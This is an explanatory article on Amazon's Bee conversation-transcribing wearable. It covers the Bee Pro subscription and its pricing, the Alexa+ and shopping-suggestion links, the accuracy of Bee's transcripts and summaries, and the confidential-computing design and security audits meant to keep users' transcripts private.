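# Amazon's Bee Pro subscription, its Alexa+ link and shopping suggestions drawn from conversations

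## What Bee is and how it came to Amazon

Bee is an Amazon service that listens to its user's conversations through a small microphone device and turns them into written summaries, to-do lists and reminders. The device sits on a wrist, clothing or the back of a phone, and the results appear in an app. On 15 October 2026, Amazon (2026) announced two new devices, the Bee Frontier and the Bee Eclipse, along with a desktop app and links to Alexa+, the company's AI assistant, and to its shopping site, Amazon.com. Through the Amazon.com link, Bee can recommend products that people mention in conversation. *Amazon's new AI devices can listen to conversations* (Bishop, 2026) reported the same day that this link works only for users who switch it on and pay for Bee Pro, the new subscription.

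Amazon sometimes calls what Bee does "recording", which can mislead because Bee converts speech to text as it comes in and then deletes the sound. A "recorded conversation" is a transcript, plus the summaries that Bee's software makes from it. Bee looks for patterns across months of this text, and AI Engineer's *Bee, Amazon*, a company profile on a developer conference's website, describes a tool that exports conversations, facts and tasks as files to the user's own computer. For most purposes, a searchable transcript is more useful than audio, both to the user and to anyone else who obtains it.

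### The startup

Maria de Lourdes Zollo and Ethan Sutin founded Bee after working together at Squad, a screen-sharing app, and at Twitter. Zollo became chief executive of the San Francisco-based company, and Sutin became chief technology officer. Bee's launch date is unclear. Aimuengheuwa (2025), in *Amazon Moves to Acquire AI Wearables Startup Bee, Returning to Consumer Tech*, dates it to 2022, while SiliconANGLE (2025) puts it in 2025. The company may have started in 2022 and released its first device in 2025.

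In July 2024 Bee closed a $7 million seed round, the early outside investment that gets a startup going. According to AI Engineer, that total included $1.5 million raised earlier, which would leave about $5.5 million of new money. Exor, the holding company of Italy's Agnelli family, led the round. The other investors, according to FinSMEs' *Bee Raises $7M in Seed Funding*, were Greycroft, New Wave VC, Banana Capital and Brian Bedol. At the time, Zollo talked of building a kind of "cloud mirror" of the user's smartphone, which is much more ambitious than taking notes.

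Bee planned to launch in the autumn of 2024. Its first device, the Bee Pioneer, had an early showing at CES 2025, the January electronics fair in Las Vegas (Rao, 2026, *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*). Bee priced it at $49.99 and shipped it only within the United States. The device is simple, with two microphones, one button and a green light that comes on while it captures voices, and is worn on a wristband or a clip.

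The owner presses a button to start and stop the Pioneer. It also stops by itself after a period of silence, which the owner can set from five minutes to 24 hours. At the longest settings, it will rarely stop by itself in ordinary life. During setup, the owner trains Bee on their voice so that the software can distinguish them from other people. Bee says the Pioneer supports 40 languages. The Android app at first offered only a few core features (summaries, suggested to-dos and a chat assistant), so only iPhone owners got the full product.

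Reports from 2025 disagree on whether the Pioneer came with a subscription. Aimuengheuwa mentions one at $19 a month. Retail Dive called a subscription "planned", and Bee's product page described a future premium plan with features including advanced search and specialized agents. Either the $19 plan had ended by the time Bee wrote that page, or it had never started.

### The sale to Amazon

Zollo announced the sale on LinkedIn on 22 July 2025. In the post, which SiliconANGLE quoted, Zollo praised Amazon as the ideal partner for taking "truly personal agentic AI" to a wider public. Agentic AI carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Amazon confirmed the plan the same day, according to *Amazon Is Acquiring Bee, an AI Wearable Startup* (Shibu, 2025). A company spokesperson told Retail Dive that the two sides had signed the deal but not yet closed it, and that every Bee employee had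 received an offer to join Amazon. Amazon did not disclose the price. Bee joined the devices and services division under Panos Panay, whom Zollo had thanked in the LinkedIn post.

Amazon had already failed with one wristband line, Halo, which it shut down in 2023 to cut costs. Other companies' AI wearables had a mixed record. In *Amazon goes shopping for an AI wearable*, Oreskovic (2025) contrasted the success of Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses with the failure of the $699 Humane Pin. Oreskovic also asked how Bee would comply with the law in US states where both parties must consent to the recording of a conversation, a question that predated the acquisition and that the acquisition did not resolve.

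Amazon could add money, reach and experience selling subscriptions. Retail Dive expected Bee's plans for a paid tier to gain momentum because Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had long treated subscriptions as a source of steady revenue. Amazon's subscription revenue had just risen 9% in a quarter, to $11.7 billion. Bee Pro launched about fifteen months after the deal became public.

Before that came a run of new features. In January 2026, again around CES, Zollo published a first update since the purchase on Amazon's news site. It described four additions:

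- **Actions** connects Bee to email and a calendar. If the user says in conversation that they need to send an email or set up a meeting, Bee can draft the message or create the invitation.
- **Daily Insights** looks for trends in the user's mood, changes in their relationships and themes that come back over several weeks, then recommends goals.
- **Voice Notes** lets the user press the button and dictate a thought.
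- **Templates** fits a summary to its setting, for instance by turning a lecture into a study plan.

GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, reported that Bee had shipped four major features in 90 days. Zollo wrote about Templates in the future tense, so only three may have shipped by January. Templates were part of the app by October.

In the same update, Zollo said that many customers bought Bee to keep track of meetings and lectures, then began asking it about themselves, such as which promises they had forgotten or how they actually spent their time. Zollo offered no usage figures, so it is hard to say how common this is, but it does explain the direction of the product. Unlike a meeting recorder, which only needs to hear meetings, a service that answers questions about someone's life works better the more of that life it hears. The later connections to email, photos, health data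 and shopping all fit that kind of service.

### What Amazon wants from it, and where Alexa+ comes in

People at Amazon keep using the phrase "ambient AI". Amazon (2026) explained it in its CES 2026 overview as products that are "there when you need them and disappear into the background". Zollo described an AI that understands and helps people everywhere, at home and on the go, and called Bee and Alexa "natural complements". Daniel Rausch, the vice president in charge of Alexa, told GeekWire that Amazon would push hard in 2026 to take Alexa+ further beyond the home, and hinted at new "personal mobile devices" to do it. Amazon would not say at that point whether it planned to connect Bee to Alexa.

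*Amazon is designing its own AI chips for Echo and Fire TV* (Tolomia, 2026) reported in July that Panay had told CNBC about a "whole roadmap of on-the-go devices" and promised that customers would not have to wait long. Panay also advised being "super skeptical" of anyone who claims to know what the AI devices of the future are. The Frontier and the Eclipse followed in October and are the obvious candidates for the devices on that roadmap, although Panay did not name them.

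Shopping does not come up in any of these earlier statements, but it does in October. Free Press Journal's *Amazon Launches Bee Frontier And Bee Eclipse AI Devices* (2026) quotes a post by Jassy on X that presents the links to Alexa+ and Amazon.com as a memory aid: "the things you mention are easy to find later". Amazon's announcement gives the example of dish soap that the user said they would buy. None of this proves that Amazon bought Bee to sell more products, but as a retailer it had an interest in what people say they need, whether or not its executives talked about it.

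Alexa+ is the successor to Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers and many other products. The original mostly handled short, fixed requests. Alexa+ runs on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which come from Amazon's own Nova family and from the AI company Anthropic. It can continue a conversation over days and carry out tasks such as ordering a takeaway, reserving a table or booking a ride. Amazon began rolling it out in March 2025 and has since opened it to all customers in the United States.

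Amazon has included Alexa+ in Prime, its paid membership for shipping, video and other benefits, at no extra charge since February 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Customers without Prime can pay $19.99 a month for the full service or use a limited free text chat on the web and in the Alexa app. Bee Pro is priced separately from Alexa+.

Alexa+ appeals to Bee because it is already in people's homes, an outlet Bee lacked as an independent startup. GeekWire reported that there were more than 600 million Alexa-enabled devices and, citing Amazon, that tens of millions of people were using Alexa+ in January 2026. A Bee user who connects the two services can ask a kitchen speaker for the title of a book a friend recommended, without taking out a phone.

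### The three devices

The hardware has changed less than the service around it. The battery figures below are the company's own estimates.

| | Bee Pioneer | Bee Frontier | Bee Eclipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Price** | $49.99 | $74.99 | From $99.99 |
| **Where it goes** | Wrist or clip | Wrist or clip | Back of a phone, by magnet |
| **Battery life per charge** | 7 days | Up to 7 days | More than 21 days |
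| **Colors** | Yellow and black bands | Lavender, Sage, Onyx | Silver, Midnight, Honey, Blush |
| **On sale** | Since before Amazon's purchase | Since 15 October 2026 | No date announced |

On paper the Frontier is a modest step up from the Pioneer. Both have the same number of microphones, a week of battery life and USB-C charging, but the Frontier costs $25 more. The clearest improvement is water resistance. Bee warned Pioneer owners not to shower or swim with the device, whereas the Frontier is rated IP67, which means it keeps out dust and survives a short time in shallow water. The Frontier also has a softer silicone band. On both devices, a button turns the microphones on and off, a light shows when they are on, and the owner can have the device switch itself off after a set period of silence.

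The Eclipse is the more unusual of the new devices. It is about the size of a credit card and attaches to the back of a phone, so the owner doesn't have to wear it. It can process conversations in the room and both sides of a phone call, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Sells Bee Frontier for $74.99, Plans Phone-Mounted Eclipse* (2026). Amazon gives the example of a call with relatives to plan a holiday, after which Bee has the arrival times and restaurant names. Because the person at the other end cannot see the indicator light, the Eclipse reminds its owner each time a recording starts to get permission from the other people on the call.

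The Eclipse does not seem to have gone on sale yet. Amazon said in October that it would be available "soon", and EconoTimes found no release date on 19 October. Bee's *Your personal wearable AI*, the service's home page, still gave no date in mid-November, and there has been no sign of a launch in the news since. Amazon could have started selling it quietly, but for now it is safest to treat the Frontier as the only one of the two new devices on sale. Its $74.99 price covers the device and basic summaries. Connections to email, Alexa+ and Amazon.com require Bee Pro, which costs extra.

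## What the Bee Pro subscription costs and includes

Bee Pro costs $11.99 a month, and new customers get the first 30 days free. EconoTimes also gives an annual price of $99.99, though Rao mentions only the monthly price. Frontier owners who don't subscribe still get conversation summaries, but their history goes back only 14 days.

| Feature | Device alone | With Bee Pro | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
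| Conversation summaries | Yes | Yes | Press reports |
| History | 14 days | Longer, reportedly unlimited | Press reports |
| Suggested tasks | No | Yes | Press reports |
| Chat assistant | No | Yes | Press reports |
| Templates | No | Yes | Press reports |
| Daily memories | No | Yes | Press reports |
| Desktop app | No | Yes | Bee and press reports |
| Email and calendar (Gmail, Google Calendar, Outlook) | No | Yes | Bee and press reports |
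| Alexa+ | No | Yes | Bee and press reports |
| Amazon.com | No | Yes | Bee and press reports |
| Photos and health data | No | Yes | Bee |

The connections are the best-documented paid features. Bee's home page offers links to mail, calendar, Alexa, photos, Amazon.com and health "with a Bee Pro subscription". Rao and EconoTimes leave out the photo and health links. In a separate FAQ, Bee also includes the desktop app in the paid plan. The other paid features come from press reports, none of which lists them all. Rao lists the chat assistant, templates and daily memories but not suggested tasks, which are actions Bee proposes after a conversation, such as a draft email. EconoTimes lists suggested tasks but not the other three. The two lists are compatible, so each reporter probably picked different items from a longer list.

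The history limit is less clear. Rao writes that subscribers get "unlimited recent conversation summaries", though "recent" implies a limit. Telecompaper's *Amazon launches new Bee personal AI devices with Pro subscription* (2026) calls the same benefit "unlimited conversation storage". Bee might delete a free user's older text after 14 days, or only hide it until the user pays. Someone who subscribes in the third month might therefore get their full history or only the last two weeks. The difference also matters for privacy, because hidden text still exists.

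Fourteen days is enough for someone who wants a record of a meeting from two days ago. It is too short to fulfill the larger promise of a service that remembers a person's life, because a theme that recurs over several weeks will not show up in two. Owners without Bee Pro also lose the chat assistant. The day after shopping for a vacuum cleaner, an early owner who writes the personal blog 248am asked Bee what price the salesman had quoted, and Bee gave the prices of two models. A Frontier owner without Bee Pro would apparently have to find that in the summaries.

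Low (2026), in *Bee unveils two AI note-taking devices*, judged that buyers need the subscription to get the most from the hardware. This is relevant to the praise from Siegler (2026), who in *Bee Here Now* found the device "pretty amazing" for "a mere $75". Siegler wrote ten days after the launch, when anyone who had bought a Frontier on the first day could still have been using Bee Pro for free.

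### What a year costs

These are first-year costs for a new Frontier owner who keeps Bee Pro after the trial, before any sales tax.

| | Annual plan | Monthly plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bee Frontier | $74.99 | $74.99 |
| Bee Pro after the free trial | $99.99 | $131.89 |
| **Total** | **$174.98** | **$206.88** |
| Full Alexa+ without Prime, 12 months | $239.88 | $239.88 |
| **Total with Alexa+** | **$414.86** | **$446.76** |

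The monthly column is based on eleven payments of $11.99, with the twelfth due around the anniversary of the purchase. The annual plan saves $31.90 in the first year and $43.89 in each full year after that. It becomes cheaper than paying monthly from the ninth paid month, so a buyer unsure about Bee loses little by starting on the monthly plan.

Few people will pay the amount in the last row of that table, because Prime includes Alexa+. Without Prime, Alexa+ costs $19.99 a month, which covers the whole household and much more than Bee. Still, a customer without Prime who wanted Alexa+ only for its Bee link would spend more on it in a year than on the Frontier and Bee Pro together, and may want to check the price of Prime first. The free text chat cannot provide the hands-free answers that Amazon advertises for Bee, and it is unclear whether it works with Bee at all.

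### Owners of the first device

Bee says in its FAQ about joining Amazon that anyone who bought a Pioneer before 15 October 2026 keeps "the same feature set you have always had, for free". New features go into Bee Pro, which Pioneer owners can subscribe to.

The Pioneer's product page, which Bee wrote before the paid plan existed, listed connections to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts. Suggested to-dos and the chat assistant were also free, and Bee added Actions in January 2026. Someone who bought a Pioneer in September for $49.99 therefore seems to have, at no further cost, much of what a Frontier owner now pays $11.99 a month for.

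Early owners have to pay for the desktop app. They probably have to pay for the Alexa+ and Amazon.com links too, because Amazon introduced both on the day of the cutoff.

Bee's promise depends on when the customer bought a Pioneer, which leaves some cases unclear. An owner who replaces a broken Pioneer with a Frontier may or may not keep the old terms. Bee could also reasonably treat a large improvement to an old feature as either old or new. Owners who rely on the exemption may want to ask Bee before they change devices.

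### The $19 fee in the 2025 reports

The $19 monthly fee that some reports gave in 2025 was most likely an early idea that Bee dropped before charging anyone.

The $19 monthly fee dates from before the Pioneer went on sale, when BTW Media reported that Bee, whose device was still in beta testing, intended to take orders by Black Friday at $49 plus the monthly fee. When news of the sale to Amazon broke, The Independent's *Amazon buys AI wristband that listens to everything you say* (2025) and Total Retail's *Amazon Buying AI Wearables Startup Bee* both described the fee as something customers were already paying. But Brecher (2025) wrote the same week, in *Amazon acquires Bee, maker of budget-friendly AI wearable without mandatory subscription*, that the wristband worked without a subscription, which agrees with Retail Dive's description of the subscription as a planned one.

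The blog 248am, written by a Bee owner, supports Brecher. Its author told readers that there was no monthly fee. A commenter objected, quoting a passage from Bee's FAQ about "Bee Premium at $12/month", with advanced search, specialized agents and custom templates. The author, who had the app open, replied that it contained no subscription option. Another commenter guessed that a larger company might buy Bee, so the exchange probably took place before Amazon bought it.

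Bee seems to have lowered its planned price from $19 to $12 while it was still independent, then waited. A pasted comment on a blog is weak evidence for this, but it is consistent with the other evidence. Bee Pro launched at $11.99, with templates among its features. If the comment is accurate, Bee had more or less settled on the price before Amazon launched the subscription.

### Rival devices and the cost of running the AI

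Other AI pendants are priced in different ways. Friend costs $99 to $129 with no subscription, according to *Friend Absorbs AI Inference Costs*, a note from the analyst firm Sacra. Friend is more a companion to talk to than a note-taker, so the comparison with Bee is loose. Limitless is closer to Bee. It sold a $99 pendant, capped AI use for free customers and charged $20 a month for unlimited use. Siegler notes that Meta has since acquired Limitless, so those prices may no longer be on offer.

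At those prices, a year of Limitless with the paid plan cost $339, while a year of the Frontier with Bee Pro costs $206.88 on the monthly plan. Friend costs nothing beyond its purchase price. Over two years, the Frontier with Bee Pro costs $274.97 with annual billing, which is more than twice the price of the most expensive Friend and less than half the $579 for Limitless.

Friend charges a one-off price, so later conversations bring in no new money. Each one still requires computing power to run the AI model, a cost known as inference. Sacra compares the company to an insurer of its own customers' usage, because the business works only if prompts stay cheap and people do not use the device too much. A buyer might wonder how long such a company can keep the service running, or how good a model it can afford.

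According to EconoTimes, Bee says subscription revenue helps pay for the AI services behind the paid features. That is plausible, because a device that listens for much of the day produces far more text for a model to process than most people would type into a chatbot.

The cost of running AI models does not fully explain which features Bee charges for. Summaries are free, although each one requires a model. Subscribers pay for the desktop app, which mostly gives them a second screen for material they already have, and for the Amazon.com connection, which could plausibly pay for itself through the sales it produces. Bee presumably also considered what people would pay for.

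### Who pays and who gains

The shopping link is part of Bee Pro, the paid tier, which costs up to $143.88 for a full year. Subscribers who turn on the Amazon.com connection see products that Amazon would like to sell them, whereas free online services usually show people products instead of charging them. There is no sign of a discount for turning the connection on.

One can read this in Amazon's favor. A service that covers its costs from subscriptions has less need to make money from its users' data. If Amazon had built Bee mainly to increase sales in its shop, charging for the shopping link would be strange, since a free link would reach many more people. Users also receive these suggestions only after signing up for a paid plan or its trial and switching the connection on. Subscribers who came for the email drafts can leave it off.

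Bee's plan for shopping suggestions also predates its purchase by Amazon. Before Bee had sold any devices, BTW Media listed them among the services the company hoped to offer, alongside writing emails and reading out notifications. The purchase changed who collects the money when a suggestion leads to a sale. An independent Bee would have had to send the customer to another company's shop. Sacra's *Amazon's integration threatens Instinct*, which compares Amazon with a startup that makes a personal AI agent, points out that Amazon already runs the cart, the delivery and the customer support. It can turn a remark about groceries into an order without involving another company.

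Amazon earns money from both the subscription and any extra purchases a subscriber makes. How the two compare depends on figures that Amazon has not published. If Amazon keeps ten cents of every extra dollar a customer spends, the Amazon.com connection would have to bring in about $1,000 a year in additional purchases to match one $99.99 subscription. Purchases the customer would have made on Amazon anyway, such as dish soap, don't count toward that total. The ten-cent assumption may be well off, but if it holds, Amazon earns more from the subscription than from the suggestions for most customers, at least at first. The balance would shift toward the suggestions if they worked unusually well, or if Amazon let other companies pay to appear in them.

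Subscription income therefore weakens Amazon's motive to profit from conversations but does not remove it, because Amazon can want both kinds of revenue. A subscriber cannot tell from the price whether a given suggestion appears because it is useful or because it generates sales.

Bee made an earlier commitment on the Pioneer's product page to "no selling or monetizing your data". Amazon can recommend products to a Bee user without selling that user's data. It is harder to see how Amazon can profit from a purchase prompted by a user's remark without monetizing the remark, even if the user agreed to it. The current home page makes a more conditional promise that not even Amazon can access a user's data "unless you choose to share it". The two promises may amount to the same thing for people who leave the Amazon.com connection off, but the newer one better describes what people who turn it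 on are buying.

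## How Bee turns speech into text and protects it

Bee promises that not even Amazon can access a user's conversations. This mostly applies to the transcripts, because Bee deletes the audio. Bee's servers need readable copies of the transcripts to write summaries, so ordinary encryption is not enough to keep Amazon's staff out.

### From sound to insight

Bee starts recording a conversation when the owner presses the button, and the indicator light comes on. According to *Hands-on with Bee, Amazon's latest AI wearable*, a double press can bookmark a passage, process the conversation so far, or do both. Holding the button starts either a voice note or a chat with the assistant.

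By default, the Pioneer stops after 15 minutes of silence. BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* warned early in 2026 that it may not stop if it keeps picking up voices. An owner who forgets about the device in a busy café could end up with a transcript of other people's conversations. BGR also noted that the light is easy to miss on a wrist. *Amazon's new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem* (Bishop, 2026) reported the day after the launch that the light mainly informs the wearer. The Pioneer product page describes settings that would pause the device in chosen places and exclude chosen topics, but only as future features.

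Software then filters out background noise, which Amazon says lets the Frontier "take note of what matters and ignore what doesn't" in a crowded restaurant. Noise filtering can separate a nearby voice from the clatter of plates, but a language model has to identify the important remarks later.

Speech recognition then turns the audio into text, probably on a server. According to its product page, Bee is testing on-device AI models with partners and is not ready to release them widely. The audio therefore seems to leave the device before Bee deletes it, though it probably exists for seconds rather than hours.

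Bee learns the owner's voice during setup and must keep some description of how it sounds to recognize it later. Bee's September 2025 privacy notice, which BGR examined, listed voice patterns among the sensitive data that Bee could collect.

The resulting transcript labels each speaker. Bee splits it into sections and summarizes each one. AIChief gives the example of an interview that Bee divides into an introduction, a product discussion and a broader talk about the industry, each in its own color. The user can tap a section to read the full text, but Bee currently lists transcripts as a Bee Pro feature. The free tier, Bee Basic, includes summaries but no transcripts.

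Bee generates insights last, using many conversations and any connected email, calendar and health data. Amazon's examples in January were how a user tends to respond under stress and promises made on Mondays that "disappear by Fridays". According to AI Directory's summary of a test by the technology news site TechCrunch, the app also asks for access to the phone's location, contacts, photos and notifications.

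An insight is a guess about the user that may not appear in any single transcript. An early version of Bee showed its owner these guesses as small facts, which the owner swiped one way to confirm or the other way to reject. VICE found this disturbing and badly made, though asking the user is a reasonable way to catch a wrong guess.

Bee sometimes guesses well. Siegler, who trained Bee only on his own voice, reports that it quickly identified the members of his family, including their names and eventually "their wants and needs". Bee may have done this from the words alone, without recognizing voices, since family members call each other by name and talk about what they want.

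### Where mistakes come in

Reviewers have been happier with Bee's summaries than with its transcripts. TechCrunch's *I tried Amazon's Bee wearable and am both intrigued and slightly creeped out* (2026) found that Bee did "a relatively good job" of summarizing but that its transcripts could be "a bit of a mess". Parts of conversations were missing, according to AI Directory's summary of the test, and users often had to correct speakers' names by hand. TechCrunch also thought the summaries were similar to those from other transcription services, such as Otter and Granola.

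A messy transcript can still produce a good summary, because a language model can often infer what a garbled sentence meant from the sentences around it, and a summary leaves out most of the details in which a mistake would show. This also makes errors harder to notice, since a summary of a badly misheard conversation can be as fluent as a summary of a clear one.

Confusing two speakers can do more damage than mishearing a word. Suppose a colleague says, "I'll send the contract on Thursday," and Bee attributes the sentence to the device's owner. Every word is correct, but the owner now has the colleague's task and no reminder that the colleague promised to do it. If this happens often, Bee could also infer that the owner often breaks promises.

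The worst failures on record come from an early version of Bee, which Victoria Song tested for several weeks for The Verge, a technology news site. According to Jawbreaker, a podcast that discussed the review, Bee struggled to tell speakers apart and turned an ordinary commute into a dramatic story about childhood memories that never happened. An invented story like that probably arises when the software writes the summary, because mishearing alone rarely produces a whole story.

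Bee has changed a lot since then, and Siegler's account from October 2026 includes nothing so strange. Siegler judged the summaries "maybe not 100% accurate" but close enough to jog the memory. That is encouraging, but it comes from one enthusiastic owner in the first days after the launch. None of these reviewers ran a proper test, which would compare Bee's output with recordings of the same conversations and count the errors.

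Siegler also describes a dispute with a hotel that had charged for a drink Siegler had not ordered. Bee had been on during the conversation with the bartender, and its summary matched Siegler's memory. That may have given Siegler the confidence to complain, but the hotel had no reason to accept the summary as proof. Siegler doubted it would count in court and thought someone could probably manipulate such a record. Siegler adds that Bee can also make recordings, which conflicts with Amazon's statement that it never stores audio, though Siegler may mean transcripts.

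Bee doesn't keep the audio, so neither side can listen to a conversation again. Professional transcription tools often keep it so that a journalist or a student can replay an unclear passage, and AIChief lists the lack of audio among Bee's shortcomings.

How much a user can check therefore depends on the plan. A Bee Pro subscriber can compare a summary with its transcript and catch claims the software invented, but cannot catch misheard words. A Bee Basic user can check the summary only against their own memory.

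Deleting the audio is still a reasonable choice. A recording captures tone of voice, background sounds and enough of each speaker to imitate them, so a thief would get far more from a year of recordings than from a year of text. Without the audio, Bee's notes are less reliable, but the data it holds is less sensitive. That suits someone who wants reminders, but anyone who needs exact wording, for example from a medical appointment or a negotiation, would be better off keeping another record.

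### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a developer conference, Bee's founding engineer, Steve Korshakov, explained how the company protects the text. Korshakov (2026) estimated in *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence for an Always-On Personal Agent* that one person wearing Bee captures about ten million tokens a year. A token is the unit of text a language model reads, usually a short word or part of a longer one.

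As a rule of thumb, a token of English is about three-quarters of a word, so ten million tokens would be roughly 7.5 million words. That is about 20,500 words a day, or a little over two hours of continuous speech. The estimate seems plausible for someone who wears Bee most of the day, and it includes what other people say. Korshakov did not explain how Bee arrived at it.

Korshakov worried more about how sensitive the text is. Within a week of starting to wear Bee, people usually tell friends and family something very private, and Korshakov thinks a week is enough to learn "virtually everything" about the wearer. That may be an exaggeration, but a year of such text would be valuable to a thief, a suspicious spouse or an advertiser.

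Encryption scrambles text so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Many online services encrypt the data they store but keep the key themselves. This protects customers if someone steals a disk, but the company can still read the data. Some messaging apps keep the keys on users' phones instead, so the company's servers only pass along scrambled text.

Bee cannot simply copy either approach. Amazon's staff could read the transcripts if Amazon kept the key, but Bee's servers could not summarize them if the key never left the phone. The phone could in principle do all the processing, but Korshakov wants Bee to run continuously, sometimes for days on one job, without draining the phone's battery or needing the phone to be online.

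Bee Private Compute, Bee's protected server system, is meant to let software read the text while keeping people out. It relies on a technique called confidential computing. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, describes how this technique runs software in a sealed-off area of a computer, where the processor encrypts the memory with keys that only it can use. Software inside the area can read the text, but an administrator looking at the memory from outside sees scrambled data, even if they work for the company that owns the machine.

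### How the key gets to the server and back out

Bee encrypts everything, and users cannot turn the encryption off. The user's iPhone or Android phone holds the only permanent copy of the key.

Before the phone sends the key, it checks the server through a process called attestation. In such systems, the server's hardware calculates a fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software at all. The hardware then signs the fingerprint in a way other machines cannot forge. Korshakov said Bee's own method was too complicated for the talk and that the company would publish the details at some point.

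Bee publishes its approved software versions in a public log using Sigstore, a system for recording software releases. The phone accepts a server's fingerprint only if it matches a version in the log. This makes it harder to target one person in secret. If someone at Amazon built a special version of the software to spy on a particular user, they would have to list it publicly, or the user's phone would not send the key.

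If the check succeeds, the phone shares the key with Bee's main server, which copies it to a limited set of similar machines inside the protected system. Those machines hold the key in memory for at most seven days. Korshakov said a 24-hour limit would interrupt Bee whenever someone did not open their phone for a day. After a week without contact, Bee presumably stops until the phone reconnects.

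Bee's home page simplifies when it refers to "encryption that only you control". The user controls the permanent key, but Amazon's machines hold working copies. If each connection starts a new seven-day period, as seems likely, those machines have a usable key nearly all the time for someone who opens the app every day. The protection therefore depends more on the sealed area around that key than on the user's control of the permanent one.

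Bee also runs its AI models on its own machines, because sending a transcript to an outside AI company would take readable text out of the protected system. These machines process the text but do not receive copies of the key. According to BGR, Bee's 2025 privacy notice had allowed it to share data with outside "AI or machine learning services". The notice may have described an earlier design or preserved the option of sharing data.

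Korshakov did not cover what happens when someone loses their phone. If the phone held the only permanent key, the owner would lose their history unless they had a backup, which would be another copy of the key to protect. According to Bee's product page, users can move between iPhone and Android because Bee is "tied to your account", so the company presumably has some way to handle the change.

### Why Amazon's ownership made it harder

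Before Amazon bought Bee, the company ran its service on AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, as an ordinary customer. AWS assures customers that its staff cannot see their data. According to AWS slides (2026), the Nitro System, which underlies its rented servers, has been "eliminating operator access" since 2017.

Such assurances cover access to a customer's data by AWS's cloud staff. After Amazon bought Bee, AWS could still keep those staff away from the data, but the customer was now a team of Amazon employees. Korshakov said that Bee therefore had to add protection against threats from inside the company, and that setting up its systems had been easier before the acquisition.

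Amazon's purchase of Bee may have left users' conversations better protected. In January, Amazon said that Bee had introduced "a new layer of privacy" since joining the company, so that neither Amazon nor Bee could access transcripts and summaries unless the customer chose to share them. This implies that Bee's staff may have been technically able to read them before.

Someone could bypass the encryption by changing the software that receives the keys, but Korshakov said Bee's engineers cannot do this alone. A separate Amazon team, possibly more than one, manages the public log and approves its entries. Bee's apps and servers accept only that team's digital signature, and senior employees must sign off on changes. Korshakov called an unnoticed change "virtually impossible" at a company of Amazon's size.

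Approval is slow, so Bee prepares its servers in two stages. It first builds a base system with the tools that measure everything loaded onto the machine. For each new release, it then adds a list of the specific software to the log. Bee keeps old versions so auditors can trace a problem to the release that caused it.

Bee also tries to limit how much unusual code anyone has to check. Korshakov counted about 20,000 lines of Bee's own security code, most of which verifies attestations. It is written in a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Bee uses established software for the rest. Korshakov had helped build custom encryption at the messaging company Telegram, later considered that questionable, and did not want to repeat it at Amazon.

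Dividing control between teams helps protect users from a curious employee or a careless engineer. It offers less protection against Amazon itself, because both teams report to the same company, and its senior managers could in theory order them to cooperate. An outsider might still notice an unexpected release in the public log, but only if someone is watching it. Users also have to trust each update to the phone app, as well as the servers, because the app holds the key and carries out the check.

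The legal terms allow far more uses of personal data than the technical design does. Bee's website now carries Amazon's general *Privacy Notice* (2026), which also covers shopping and Alexa. The notice allows Amazon to use personal information to recommend products and develop generative AI models, whereas Bee promised on the Pioneer's product page never to train AI models on users' data. If the encryption works, however, Amazon cannot read the transcripts and so cannot train a model on them.

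The notice matters more for information outside the transcripts. It lists a device's location and times of use among the data Amazon may collect. Korshakov said that Bee encrypts everything, but a company usually needs some records to run a service and bill for it. Records of when a person's Bee was on could be revealing even without the conversations themselves.

### What Trail of Bits found

Amazon paid the security firm Trail of Bits to examine Bee Private Compute. EconoTimes reports that the firm found 21 issues. After reviewing Amazon's fixes, the firm classified 17 as resolved, two as partly resolved and two as unresolved. The report with these results is dated 9 September 2026, about five weeks before Bee Pro launched.

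Amazon fixed most of the problems, which is a good sign, but EconoTimes does not give the severity ratings or say which parts of the system the firm examined. The two unresolved issues could be serious flaws or minor ones that Amazon decided not to fix.

An earlier audit of a similar system shows how much the ratings matter. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) covers twelve weeks of work on the servers that run AI features for WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app. The firm found 28 issues there:

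| Severity | Issues in the WhatsApp audit |
|---|---|
| High | 8 |
| Medium | 4 |
| Low | 4 |
| Informational | 12 |

Informational findings are usually suggestions or observations rather than urgent dangers, and they made up over 40% of that total. If Bee's 21 issues followed a similar pattern, about six would be of high severity and nine informational. They may not have, because the two systems differ in important ways. NCC Group (2025), another security firm that reviewed WhatsApp's system, confirmed that the system does not keep user data after processing a request. Bee is supposed to remember months of conversation, so a successful attacker might get much more from it.

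The WhatsApp audit also shows that auditors are good at finding problems that an ordinary user would never spot and that can undermine a design that looks sound on paper. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that a server's proof of its identity originally contained nothing to show when the server had produced it, so a phone might accept an old proof from a system that was no longer safe. Meta also added a check that the processor's own security software was up to date.

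Even careful auditors cannot prove that they have found every flaw in a system, because they have limited time and often examine only selected parts. For example, NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) on Google's Private AI Compute describes a review of the overall design, followed by detailed work on chosen components. Auditors also have to trust some things they haven't checked. In the WhatsApp review, NCC Group noted that the guarantees relied mainly on security technology from the chip makers AMD and NVIDIA, so a flaw in those chips could weaken the system even if its own code was correct.

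An audit also covers only the version of the software that was examined. Attestation can help, because it lets a phone confirm which version a server is running. But as Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues argue, users also need evidence that the code deserves their trust. Users can learn from Bee's public log that an approved version is running, but not what that version does.

Apple has disclosed more about Private Cloud Compute, its own protected AI servers. According to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024), Apple published the code for certain key security components and gave researchers a virtual environment in which to run and inspect the software. Korshakov said that Bee can give outside audit firms any version it has deployed but does not make this material public. Most users therefore have to rely on auditors chosen by Amazon. Amazon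 pays these auditors, which is normal in this business, and a security firm has a reputation to protect, but the client usually helps decide what the firm examines. Trail of Bits publishes only the reports that its clients clear for release.

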